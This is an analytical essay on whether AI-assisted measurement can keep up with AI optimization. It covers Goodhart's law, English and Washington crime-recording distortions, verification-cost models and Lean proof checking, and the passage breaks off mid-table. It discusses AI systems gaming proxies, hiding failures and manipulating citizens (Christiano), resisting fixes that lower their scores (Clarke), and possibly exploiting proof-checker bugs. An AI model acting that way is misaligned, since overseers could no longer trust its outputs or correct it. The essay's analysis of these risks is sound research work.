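# Whether AI-assisted measurement can keep pace with AI-driven optimization of outcomes

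## The worry about optimized proxies and the reply that AI will measure more

Organisations that want to improve something they cannot observe directly, such as public safety, learning or health, usually pick a number that moves with it and try to improve that number. This works well enough until someone finds a way to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the search for such ways far more powerful, but it also makes many kinds of measurement cheaper, from reading satellite images to interviewing thousands of people. Critics expect optimisation to outpace measurement, so that societies run by capable AI will drift towards whatever is easy to count. Optimists expect measurement to widen and correct itself fast enough to prevent this.

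### Recorded crime in England and Wales

England and Wales have two main sources of crime statistics. Police forces count the offences they record, and interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit households and ask people aged 16 and over what crimes they experienced in the past twelve months, including those not reported to the police. In January 2013 government statisticians compared similar categories of offence in the two sources. According to the BBC's *Fall in crime in England and Wales 'may be exaggerated'*, police-recorded offences had fallen by 33% in five years, while the survey suggested a fall of 17%, about half as much. John Flatley, one of the statisticians, pointed to "the culture and informal pressure of having targets and expectations", and thought tighter budgets might also have led forces to record less.

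In this case, the outcome, meaning the state of the world that people care about, is less crime. The count of recorded offences is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome. A proxy becomes a target when someone gains by improving it, as a police force does if its reputation depends on the count. Ground truth means the trusted direct observations that people use to check a cheaper measure. The household survey comes close to being ground truth because no police officer can alter what a householder tells an interviewer.

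The survey only comes close, because it leaves out businesses and young children and its results depend on how the questions are asked. From face-to-face questions, the Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 72,000 victims of domestic violence in the year to March 2023. When respondents filled in a confidential section themselves, the estimate of people who had suffered domestic abuse involving force was about 491,000.

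In 2014 the police inspectorate, HMIC, examined more than 8,000 reports of crime to see how many police had recorded. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* estimated that police failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or over 800,000 a year. The reasons are less clear. Public Sector Executive, a trade magazine, reported that the inspectorate rejected the claim that officers were pressured to manipulate figures, yet 39% of the staff who made recording decisions described performance and other pressures in the inspectorate's survey. A parliamentary committee blamed targets for eroding the quality of the data. The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* quotes that verdict but argues that a small number of targets, used with care, can still improve policing.

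The proxy then became more accurate. The Office for National Statistics reports that by 2021 police were recording 92% of the offences they should have recorded, up from 81% in 2014. For violent offences, the rate rose from 67% to 90%. Largely because of this improvement, recorded crime rose in the second half of the 2010s while the survey continued to show a decline. Anyone who had only the police figures would have concluded that crime was rising.

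### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it for control. Goodhart's law now refers more broadly to the tendency of a proxy to lose its link with the outcome once the proxy becomes a target. The closely related Campbell's law says that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more reason people have to distort it.

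The link can break in several ways, and better measurement does not help equally with all of them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four. In the regressional case the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error:

M = G + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution.

Choosing the options with the highest M selects partly for high G and partly for errors that inflate M. Suppose G and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the error averages zero. Then an option that scores ten points above average on M is expected to be only five points above average on G. A more precise instrument reduces this loss, but some remains unless the instrument is exact.

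Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, much as a wind gauge misreads a storm beyond its design limits. The remedy is to collect ground truth from the new conditions, since more data from the old ones will not show that the relationship has changed. In causal failure, the intervention changes the relationship. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills will slow the wind if they build enough of them. Adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly legendary) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. In such cases the measurer needs a measure that the other side cannot manipulate, as the household survey was for the police.

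How much this matters depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise a metric. A desk sergeant with a quota might classify a few borderline cases to help meet it. Software that tests thousands of policies against the same metric will find ways to raise it that no sergeant would think of, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially critical for AI.

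### Christiano's argument that repair will fail

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turns the general worry into a forecast. He describes what would happen if alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, failed. Part I describes a slow decline that could happen without any machine rebelling.

The worry starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement distinguishes good help from bad, so the helper has to understand what makes help good. Christiano lists similar pairs: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, raising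 reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live well, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources. In each pair, the measurable goal is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap by searching through enormous numbers of strategies.

People will therefore build proxies for the outcomes they care about and have AI optimize them, and for some time life will improve. Later, the proxies will stop tracking those outcomes. Christiano imagines law enforcement that reduces complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, at first by doing its job and eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Because people report their sense of security in surveys, the manipulation would also distort the kind of instrument that exposed the gap in English crime figures.

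In Christiano's account, people at first recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions against abuse. The reform of crime recording after 2014 is a fair example. But as the system becomes more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for people to do directly by reasoning. They then have to repair it by trial and error, which requires a score, and that score is again something easy to measure. Eventually, large attempts at a fix meet resistance from the many systems whose targets the fix would hurt. There may never be a point when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer for a while.

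The argument turns on this last stage. If people can go on repairing proxies with tools that they have reason to trust, Part I describes a recurring nuisance. (In Part II Christiano adds that automated safeguards would face the same pressures as the systems they police.)

### Dantzig's vinegar

An early objection to Christiano holds that people usually notice when a method is solving the wrong problem. Its example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to problems made up of linear equations and limits. Dantzig gathered nutritional data with some care and used the algorithm to plan a diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more rounds went no better, and he settled for a common-sense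 diet.

On this view, computing in general followed the same course. People tried computers on everything, found out where they helped and mostly limited them to those uses, though someone in 1950 might have feared that love, honour and justice would drop out of a world run by arithmetic. Two further doubts accompanied the objection. One was whether the machine learning already in use by the end of the 2010s showed any sign of the predicted drift. The other was why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits of the technology, such as its need for large datasets.

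The diet is a favourable case for the objection because its absurdity was plain on first reading, and the person running the program would also have had to drink the vinegar. Problems with crime figures are harder to notice. The Office for National Statistics describes the police count gradually falling relative to the survey between 2004 and 2013, which suggests that compliance with the counting rules was eroding for nine years. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, reported that the inspector general of Washington, D.C., had found the police department's controls on crime reporting badly broken between 2015 and 2025. The inspector general traced classification errors to the loss in 2013 of an independent unit that reviewed the statistics, and did not indicate fraud or intent. The investigation began only after the federal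 government had accused the department of manipulating its figures.

People who notice that a proxy has failed may also be unable to fix the problem. Dantzig never got a usable diet out of the program, but he was free to go back to judgement. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke 2020) gives reasons why a society that leaves most of its economy to AI might not have that freedom. A firm or government that gives up an effective optimizer falls behind rivals that keep theirs, and those who profit from the system will lobby to protect it. Every official indicator will look healthy, so people who sense that something is wrong will have no agreed evidence to point to. Meanwhile, the human skills needed to replace the machines decay, and the AI systems may work against any change that lowers their scores. Clarke adds that institutions made of people are at least partly legible, so officers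 who tamper with figures tend to get caught, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed this in a comment on the essay, arguing that an AI system that replaces a single person may well be easier to inspect than the person was.

The objection still holds, but only conditionally, because people correct a bad proxy if some independent measure reveals the error while they can still act on it. How far the objection applies therefore depends on who will supply such measures and how quickly.

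### The reply that AI will supply the measures

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a reply in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The paper is about catastrophic risk rather than Goodhart's law, but the tools it proposes are largely for observing and checking. They include automated forecasting and fact-checking, treaty verification, early detection of dangerous viruses, and monitoring that avoids the usual invasions of privacy. Forethought argues that, by automating reasoning, AI makes practical many approaches that used to need too much labour. It also argues that when AI is advancing quickly, bringing a protective application forward by a few months may be enough for it to arrive before the danger it addresses, and that people can build such tools on their own initiative, without the broad agreement that slowing AI down might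 require.

The follow-ups are more specific. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes forecasts available as easily as a web search, scenario planning on demand, and automated investigation of public records, all meant to help people "keep pace with faster technological change". Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI systems inside a secure store of an institution's data that continuously compare its internal records with its public claims. It suggests that such systems might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The overview of the series, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), argues that people with such tools would be much better placed to notice problems and deal with them, though it does not promise that all will go well.

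Crime figures illustrate the idea. The inspectorate's 2014 audit covered some 8,000 reports. A language model could compare every call to the police with the officer's record of it, every day, and flag the mismatches. If someone learned to fool that check, a new one could replace it within weeks. Christiano's stage of repair, which was supposed to end when the work outgrew human reasoning, would go on indefinitely, because the reasoning available for repairs would grow along with the system that needed them.

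That is a strong reply, but it depends on six premises that can fail separately, and all six must hold for the same outcome. A cheap and accurate map of poverty, for example, does not help us measure justice.

1. AI lowers the cost of measuring. For this to be true the whole cost has to fall, including the cost of collecting ground truth, finding the measure's errors and acting on what it shows. A model can code a million interview answers for very little, but someone still has to establish how often it codes them wrongly.

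2. AI widens what people can measure. It is not enough to count more cheaply what they counted before. Outcomes that now go unmeasured, including the harder half of Christiano's pairs, must come within reach, with an error that people can estimate. Some of the obstacles are matters of time. Forethought concedes that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and this feedback delay, the wait between an action and the moment its real result can be observed, does not shrink because computing is cheap.

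3. Measurement capacity grows as fast as optimization. Measurement capacity is the range of outcomes that people can measure at an affordable cost, with known error and in time to act. This premise compares two rates of growth, so impressive progress in measurement does not settle it. If AI's ability to do tasks grows faster than people's ability to verify the results, the shortfall (known as the measurability gap) widens even while both improve.

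4. The measures survive being targeted. A new measure must keep its link with the outcome after people and AI systems begin to optimize against it. Failing that, someone has to replace it faster than others learn to exploit it, or hold it out, which means keeping it away from all training and rewards so that it can serve as a check. Holding out is difficult to sustain, since the better a measure is, the more tempting it becomes to reward people by it. Forethought itself recommends building new benchmarks for AI partly because developers will treat them as targets.

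5. The checks are independent enough. When one AI system checks another, the checker has to catch the cases that the other gets wrong. If both go wrong on the same cases, which is called correlated error, a second opinion adds confidence and little else. Independence must also hold up against people who want to defeat the check: Forethought accepts that verifying the claims of an institution that doctors its own data is substantially harder than checking an honest one.

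6. The cost to the people measured is tolerable. Constant measurement takes time and privacy, and it can do harm when it is wrong, as when an automated audit accuses an honest official of lying. It can also spoil its own results through reactivity, a change in people's behaviour or answers caused by being measured. The premise needs methods that keep these costs low enough for people to accept them and to go on answering truthfully. Forethought's proposal is an auditor that reads confidential data, reports only its findings and then deletes the data. Forethought also expects the most useful versions to need very high reliability.

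## What it means for measurement to keep pace: two cost curves

Measurement and optimization have no common unit, so we need another way to tell whether one is keeping pace with the other. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of having an AI system do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. They expect the first cost to collapse and the second to stay high, so that AI will do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

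### The two costs

The cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP)).

H is the difficulty of the task, or its "entropy", which is roughly how many things an AI system would have to measure to do it well. Business strategy has a high H. K_C is the stock of computing power, A is public knowledge such as scientific papers, and K_IP is knowledge that firms keep to themselves, such as logs of unusual cases. Doubling either the computing power or the total stock of knowledge halves the cost of every task.

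The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm.

Here w is the wage of the expert who does the checking, and t_fb is the feedback delay, which can range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a venture capital investment. S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience, where "nm" stands for "non-measurable" because nobody has yet turned this know-how into rules or data. A long delay raises the cost even if reading the work takes an hour, because whoever approved it stays answerable until the result comes in. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often predict the result without waiting for it.

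Firms give a task to AI when c_A is below w, the amount they would pay a person to do it. People can afford to verify the task when c_H is below the verification budget B, the most that anyone will pay for the check. The share of all tasks that meet the first condition is m_A, the share that meet the second is m_H, and the share that meet both is s_v, the verifiable share. The measurability gap is m_A − m_H.

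Where AI does work that people cannot afford to check, Goodhart's law has free rein. MIT Sloan, in a summary of the paper, gives the everyday case of software: AI systems write more than anyone can review line by line, and often "the code ships anyway". Catalini and colleagues call output that scores well but fails its purpose "counterfeit utility", and put its volume at

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a,

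where L_a is the amount of work that AI does and τ runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the AI pursues what people intend. With 1,000 hours of AI work, 60% of it verified and τ at 0.9, the waste comes to 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 hours. In this equation s_v has to mean the verified share of the work that AI does, rather than of all tasks, and the authors read it that way.

### Three tasks over five years

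Consider three tasks: writing code that comes with automatic tests, running a tutoring programme for a year, and designing a policy whose health effects take 20 years to appear. As hypothetical values, suppose w and B are both 100 and S_nm starts at 0.8. The tests on the code take an hour, so checking it costs almost nothing. Checking the tutoring costs 100 × 1 / 0.8 = 125, and checking the policy costs 2,500. Suppose also that each year the cost of automating each task halves and the cost of checking it falls by 5%. Each pair in the table gives the cost of doing the task and then the cost of checking it.

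| Year | Code | Tutoring | Policy | m_A | m_H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 / under 1 | 300 / 125 | 1,200 / 2,500 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 / under 1 | 75 / 113 | 300 / 2,256 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 5 / under 1 | 19 / 102 | 75 / 2,036 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 3 / under 1 | 9 / 97 | 38 / 1,934 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The code is cheap to write and check throughout. Tutoring becomes cheap to provide in year 2 but cheap to check only in year 5, so for three years schools could run AI tutors without an affordable way to find out whether pupils were learning. The policy becomes cheap to design in year 4, but with the cost of checking it falling 5% a year, checking stays over budget until year 63.

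A government would spend more on evaluating a national health policy than a school spends on evaluating its tutors. The basic model has one budget for all tasks, although the paper says that B reflects what a task is worth. With a budget of 3,000, the policy would count as verifiable from the start, because the formula converts waiting time into a cost that the budget can cover. But no amount of money lets anyone observe in year 4 what will happen 20 years later.

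### Why the authors expect the gap to widen

In the simplified version of the model, m_A rises in proportion to computing power until it reaches 1. Verification depends on people's experience, which Catalini and colleagues expect to shrink. People learn to check work by doing it first, and if AI takes over the routine part, firms will train fewer juniors. Experience changes over time according to

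change in S_nm = T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm,

where T_m is the share of people's time that goes into routine work, T_sim is the share that goes into simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. It settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d. If routine work takes 40% of people's time, practice takes 10% and a tenth of experience fades each year, S_nm settles at 5. If routine work then drops to 10%, S_nm settles at 2 and every check costs two and a half times as much. To prevent this, practice would have to rise to 40% of people's time.

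It is uncertain whether this has begun. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, reviews the labour-market studies. One of them, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% in relative terms since late 2022. Another, by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms adopting generative AI, mostly because they hired more slowly. But people can do many AI-exposed jobs from home, and Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply after accounting for remote work. Gan also tested for a fall in entry-age employment and found none, though the data did not cover hiring. Whether fewer juniors now will mean fewer or worse checkers later is still untested, because the effect would take years to show.

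The other reason is that experts turn their own knowledge into training data. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction adds to K_IP and makes the next contract cheaper to automate. An expert who refuses loses the fee to someone who accepts, so refusing protects nobody. But the same corrections could help train checkers, and Catalini and colleagues recommend collecting records of failures and outcomes because these records make verification cheaper. Their formula for c_H, however, has no term for knowledge, so in their core equations experts' data speeds up only automation.

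### What would close it

Each remedy the paper proposes for the gap changes a term in c_H or raises the limit on c_H. Observability tools condense an AI system's actions into signals that an expert can read quickly, which shortens the effective feedback delay. Simulated practice, a kind of flight simulator for office work, raises S_nm. Liability and compulsory insurance raise B, because a firm that must pay for failures will spend more on preventing them. Public ground truth, such as open registries of outcomes and failures, saves each firm from rediscovering what others already know. The paper proposes government funding for these records, since a firm that builds one pays the full cost but gets little of the benefit. In the worked example, either raising B to 130 or halving the feedback delay would make tutoring verifiable from the start.

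If these remedies advance faster than automation costs fall, the result is what Catalini and colleagues call the augmented economy. AI multiplies what people can do, and its use expands only as far as someone can verify and insure it. Experiments become cheap enough for people to try ideas and careers quickly, and good diagnosis, individual teaching and expert public administration become affordable for everyone. Catalini and colleagues do not call for slowing AI down, which they consider futile. Their position is close to Forethought's, with the conditions spelled out. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of when firms will buy in work from AI agents, gives some grounds for optimism: where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should become easier as the tools improve.

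The authors acknowledge limits to two of the remedies. Simulation can bring people up to the frontier of knowledge but not past it, because AI can do any task that someone can simulate perfectly. And expertise may cost more than it saves. If wages rise with experience to the power 1.5, an expert with twice the experience checks in half the time but earns 2.8 times as much per hour, so the check costs 41% more. Training many more experts might lower their wages, but the authors take wages as given.

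### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

In *Import AI 447*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the paper sympathetically but asked whether it was "theory slop" (Clark, 2026). He suspected that AI had written parts of it and thought some of the economic theory was there "for the performance of theory". Catalini and colleagues, who still list it as a working paper, thank four chatbots for help with the manuscript, though that does not settle whether the argument is sound.

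The algebra proves less than it appears to, because it assumes that verification grows slowly. Computing power and knowledge lower c_A but do not appear in c_H. The definition of verification reinforces this assumption, since a check is reclassified as execution once a machine can carry it out, as with running a test on code. On that definition, the automatic tests in the worked example would not count as human verification. Human verification then includes only the checks that machines cannot yet do, so it would look like a bottleneck however much measurement improved.

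Separate arguments for a human limit mostly concern responsibility. Gan explicitly assumes that people will keep doing some of the evaluation because they cannot fully delegate certification and liability. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI where errors have serious consequences, argues that if AI does the checking, someone must check its work, and the last check falls to a person with limited time. More accurate AI may not make that person's job easier, since human inspectors tend to miss rare errors. If applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) adds that even a perfect AI check would establish correctness without making anyone accountable.

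But a signature only settles who answers for a result. The signatory's knowledge of the result could still grow quickly, and the speed of that growth is what matters for measurement. *Theory Slop*, a blog post written with AI help, objects that an AI with the judgement Catalini and colleagues foresee would need no human checker. That goes too far, because people would still have reason to check a capable system that might be pursuing a different goal. The post also points out that licensing already deters doctors, lawyers and engineers from approving unchecked work. These professions have a high B in the model, and Catalini and colleagues agree that they will keep paying for experts.

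Gan's own model puts the disagreement into a single number. The share of output that gets a check is

m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1,

where m is the share of checking that machines can scale up, V is the available human capacity, κ is the human effort that each item needs and G is the number of items. With m at 0.2 and enough people for half of the human load, 60% of the output gets a check. If output doubles, the share falls to 40%. If m is 1, everything gets a check at any volume. Critics in effect assume that m will stay low where it matters, and optimists that it will rise. Even an affordable check may not happen, however. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how carefully to check what they delegate, and finds that a small change in ability can tip them abruptly from checking AI's work to not checking it.

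The measurability gap also compares two totals without accounting for whether they cover the same tasks. If AI can do five tasks out of ten and people can afford to verify five, the gap is zero. All of AI's work is verifiable if these are the same five tasks, and none of it is if they don't overlap. Catalini and colleagues concede that the danger depends on m_A − s_v, the share of tasks that AI can do affordably and people cannot affordably check. They keep the gap as a rough gauge because, they argue, it rises with this share when automation spreads faster than verification. That holds in the worked example but not in general.

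The two cost curves are also linked. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored 17,893 work tasks on how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system when it succeeds. Among tasks that passed a test of physical feasibility, ease of verifying success was one of the two lowest-scoring features. Tasks that are hard to check are often hard to train AI to do, which should keep c_A high where c_H is high and so narrow the gap. This protection is incomplete because a developer who cannot measure the outcome can still train on a proxy, which is how Christiano expects the trouble to start.

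### When AI does the checking

Catalini and colleagues do consider verification by AI. The cost of a check then becomes the lower of two numbers:

c_H* = min(w × t_fb / S_nm, ξ / K_C),

where ξ is the amount of computing that a check requires. As K_C grows, ξ / K_C approaches zero, every task comes within budget and the gap closes on paper. The authors call this false confidence, because a checker built like the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. They therefore multiply the rate at which AI drifts away from human intent by a correlation penalty, which they assume to be much greater than 1 and do not estimate. If the errors turned out to be nearly independent, most of the penalty would disappear, and the case for AI checking would be much stronger.

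The term for the cheap AI check also leaves out the feedback delay, a problem that even an independent checker would not solve. If an AI check of the 20-year policy cost 1,000 today and the price halved each year, it would come within budget in year 4, two decades before the effects of a policy adopted that year appeared. The AI would be forecasting those effects, much as an experienced official does when judging a policy before its results are known. Such forecasts can be very useful, but someone still has to find out how accurate they are.

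The formula also treats human and AI checks as alternatives, but in practice people can combine them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that filters out invalid scientific solutions before scarce experts review the rest, and is designed to avoid rejecting valid ones. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed proofs are wrong, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. The experts then have 28 proofs to read. A wrong proof that gets through takes up some of their time, but they may never see a correct proof that the filter rejects.

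### What the available figures show

Catalini and colleagues do not estimate m_A or m_H for any real economy. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, comes closest to measuring a cost ratio. With two of the cheaper models, generating an article cost about 0.1 cents, and having an AI agent fact-check it cost over 20 cents. At those prices, a million articles would cost about $1,000 to write and more than $200,000 to check, so AI verification is not yet close to free. Still, 20 cents may be trivial for a newspaper checking one article. The ratio also rises whenever writing gets cheaper, even if checking gets no more expensive.

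Cheaper generation hardly reduces the cost of checked results when verification costs far more. If an article costs 0.1 cents to write and 20 cents to check, halving the cost of writing lowers the total only from 20.1 to 20.05 cents. *NOVA* (2026) shows that verification sets the pace of discovery when it is much the larger cost. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that each reader who needs to verify a scientific result bears the cost of verification again, so even a small reduction in that cost benefits everyone who checks the result later.

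Gan also looked at peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number of reviews has kept up with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers have become less confident. Counting reviews alone would miss both changes. Gan's data do not show why they happened, or whether worse papers got through.

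### Four senses of keeping pace

Reviewing at ICLR kept up in quantity but perhaps not in quality. Claims about AI and measurement are similarly ambiguous, and an AI tutoring programme can illustrate four possible meanings of "keeping pace".

Measurement keeps pace on cost if people will still pay the total bill for checking as the amount of work grows, even if checking costs more than doing the work. In the worked example, checking tutoring comes within the verification budget in year 5, when it still costs about ten times as much as the tutoring itself. But if cheap tutoring leads a school system to run 50 programmes where it used to run one, the system must pay for 50 evaluations or evaluate only a sample.

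Coverage concerns which outcomes people can afford to check. The natural measure is s_v / m_A, the share of the tasks AI can do affordably that people can also verify. In the worked example, it falls from 1 to 1/3 by year 4 and recovers to 2/3 in year 5. Coverage can shrink even while every existing measure gets cheaper. For example, if AI tutors begin to shape pupils' curiosity as well as their arithmetic, better arithmetic tests will not measure the effect on curiosity.

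Measurement is fast enough when its results arrive before the next decision that needs them, so the feedback delay must be shorter than the time between changes. A year-end exam might be free and perfectly accurate, but if the AI tutor changes its method every week, the school will learn about dozens of changes at once, too late to reverse the bad ones.

A test lacks validity under pressure if it predicts later learning well among ordinary pupils but stops doing so once an AI tutor has spent a year discovering what raises the score. The cost curves do not capture this, because c_H is the same whether or not anyone is trying to beat the check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) demonstrated the problem in a deliberately tiny system. Verifiers that had learned to recognise good answers failed under optimization pressure, and fresh labels from the real world repaired them. This repair may also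 work at a larger scale, but that is still a conjecture. If it does, people will have to keep paying for new labels for as long as the optimization continues, and c_H should include that expense.

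## When an outcome is easier to check than to produce

Hopes that people can keep up with AI often rest on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. If this holds widely, people can supervise systems much more capable than themselves, since they only need to recognise good work. Checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding one. It is much less clear that checking is easier for the outcomes Christiano worries about, such as whether someone's life is going well.

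### Sudoku and the class NP

A Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place. The solver must fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. If 50 cells are blank, there are 9^50 ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10^47. Clever methods rule out most of these at once, but a hard puzzle still takes a lot of trial and error. To verify a finished grid, a reader only has to check 27 groups of nine digits and confirm that the original clues are unchanged.

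Computer scientists place puzzles like this in a class called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has some evidence, such as the completed grid, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. For larger versions of Sudoku, the solving time of every known method can grow exponentially. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

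The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that NP is a poor guide to problems in general, because by definition it contains only problems whose answers are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually halts, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt. Defenders of the asymmetry reply that a customer can reject a baffling program and ask for one that obviously halts, or for a proof that it does. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check becomes easy if the producer also supplies the primes. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on how much evidence the producer has to supply.

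For some tasks, more evidence hardly helps. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of translation, where making sure a paragraph is right more or less means translating it again. And some work, such as a fake scientific paper, takes much more effort to refute than to make.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second without sleep would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean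 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

One of the four things they had checked was the statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal version that experts had vetted carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project it was part of. Roughly, the statement is that if zeta equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

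Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, or kernels, checked the export. These are fairly small programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier steps by Lean's rules. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

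None of this required anyone to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of AI. Its 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

The checkers had needed strengthening a few months earlier. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them during 2026, and some users began to wonder whether an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this unless asked, but decided that the remedy was a checker with its own proof of correctness. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which assumes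 that standard set theory is consistent. A version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the first. AI had made an instrument less secure, and within months people used AI to make it more secure than before, which is a good example of what optimists hope for.

Formal proofs also take less effort to produce than they once did. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

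### What people still had to check

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and leave it to people to manage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

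A false statement at least has no valid proof. It is easier to be misled by a true statement that covers less than the reader assumes. Xena looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code, and found that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

The human work therefore grows with the length of the statement and the definitions behind it, regardless of the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement takes a couple of lines and uses definitions that experts had already vetted. By contrast, Xena notes that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

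The same issue arises when people prove that software is correct. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the engineers of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, spent about ten times as long proving it correct as designing and building it. AI now does much of the proving. Lean's developers (2026) describe an AI that converted the compression program zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that stored every file unchanged could satisfy the same theorem, so someone also has to think of requiring that the files get smaller.

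*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, makes a similar distinction. Its strictest procedure treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possible attempts to deceive, but still assumes that no person has made an error in the theorem statement.

### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalised from cases like these. According to "verifier's law", which he set out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that matter:

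- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: people can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions from worse to better.

The table applies these properties to four outcomes. The scores are rough judgements.

| Property | Mathematical proof | Software feature | New diet | School reform |
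|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, given the statement | Mostly | Yes for illness, less so for enjoyment | No, people want different things from schools |
| Speed | Seconds to hours | Seconds for tests, months for effects on users | Years | Years, or decades for effects on adult life |
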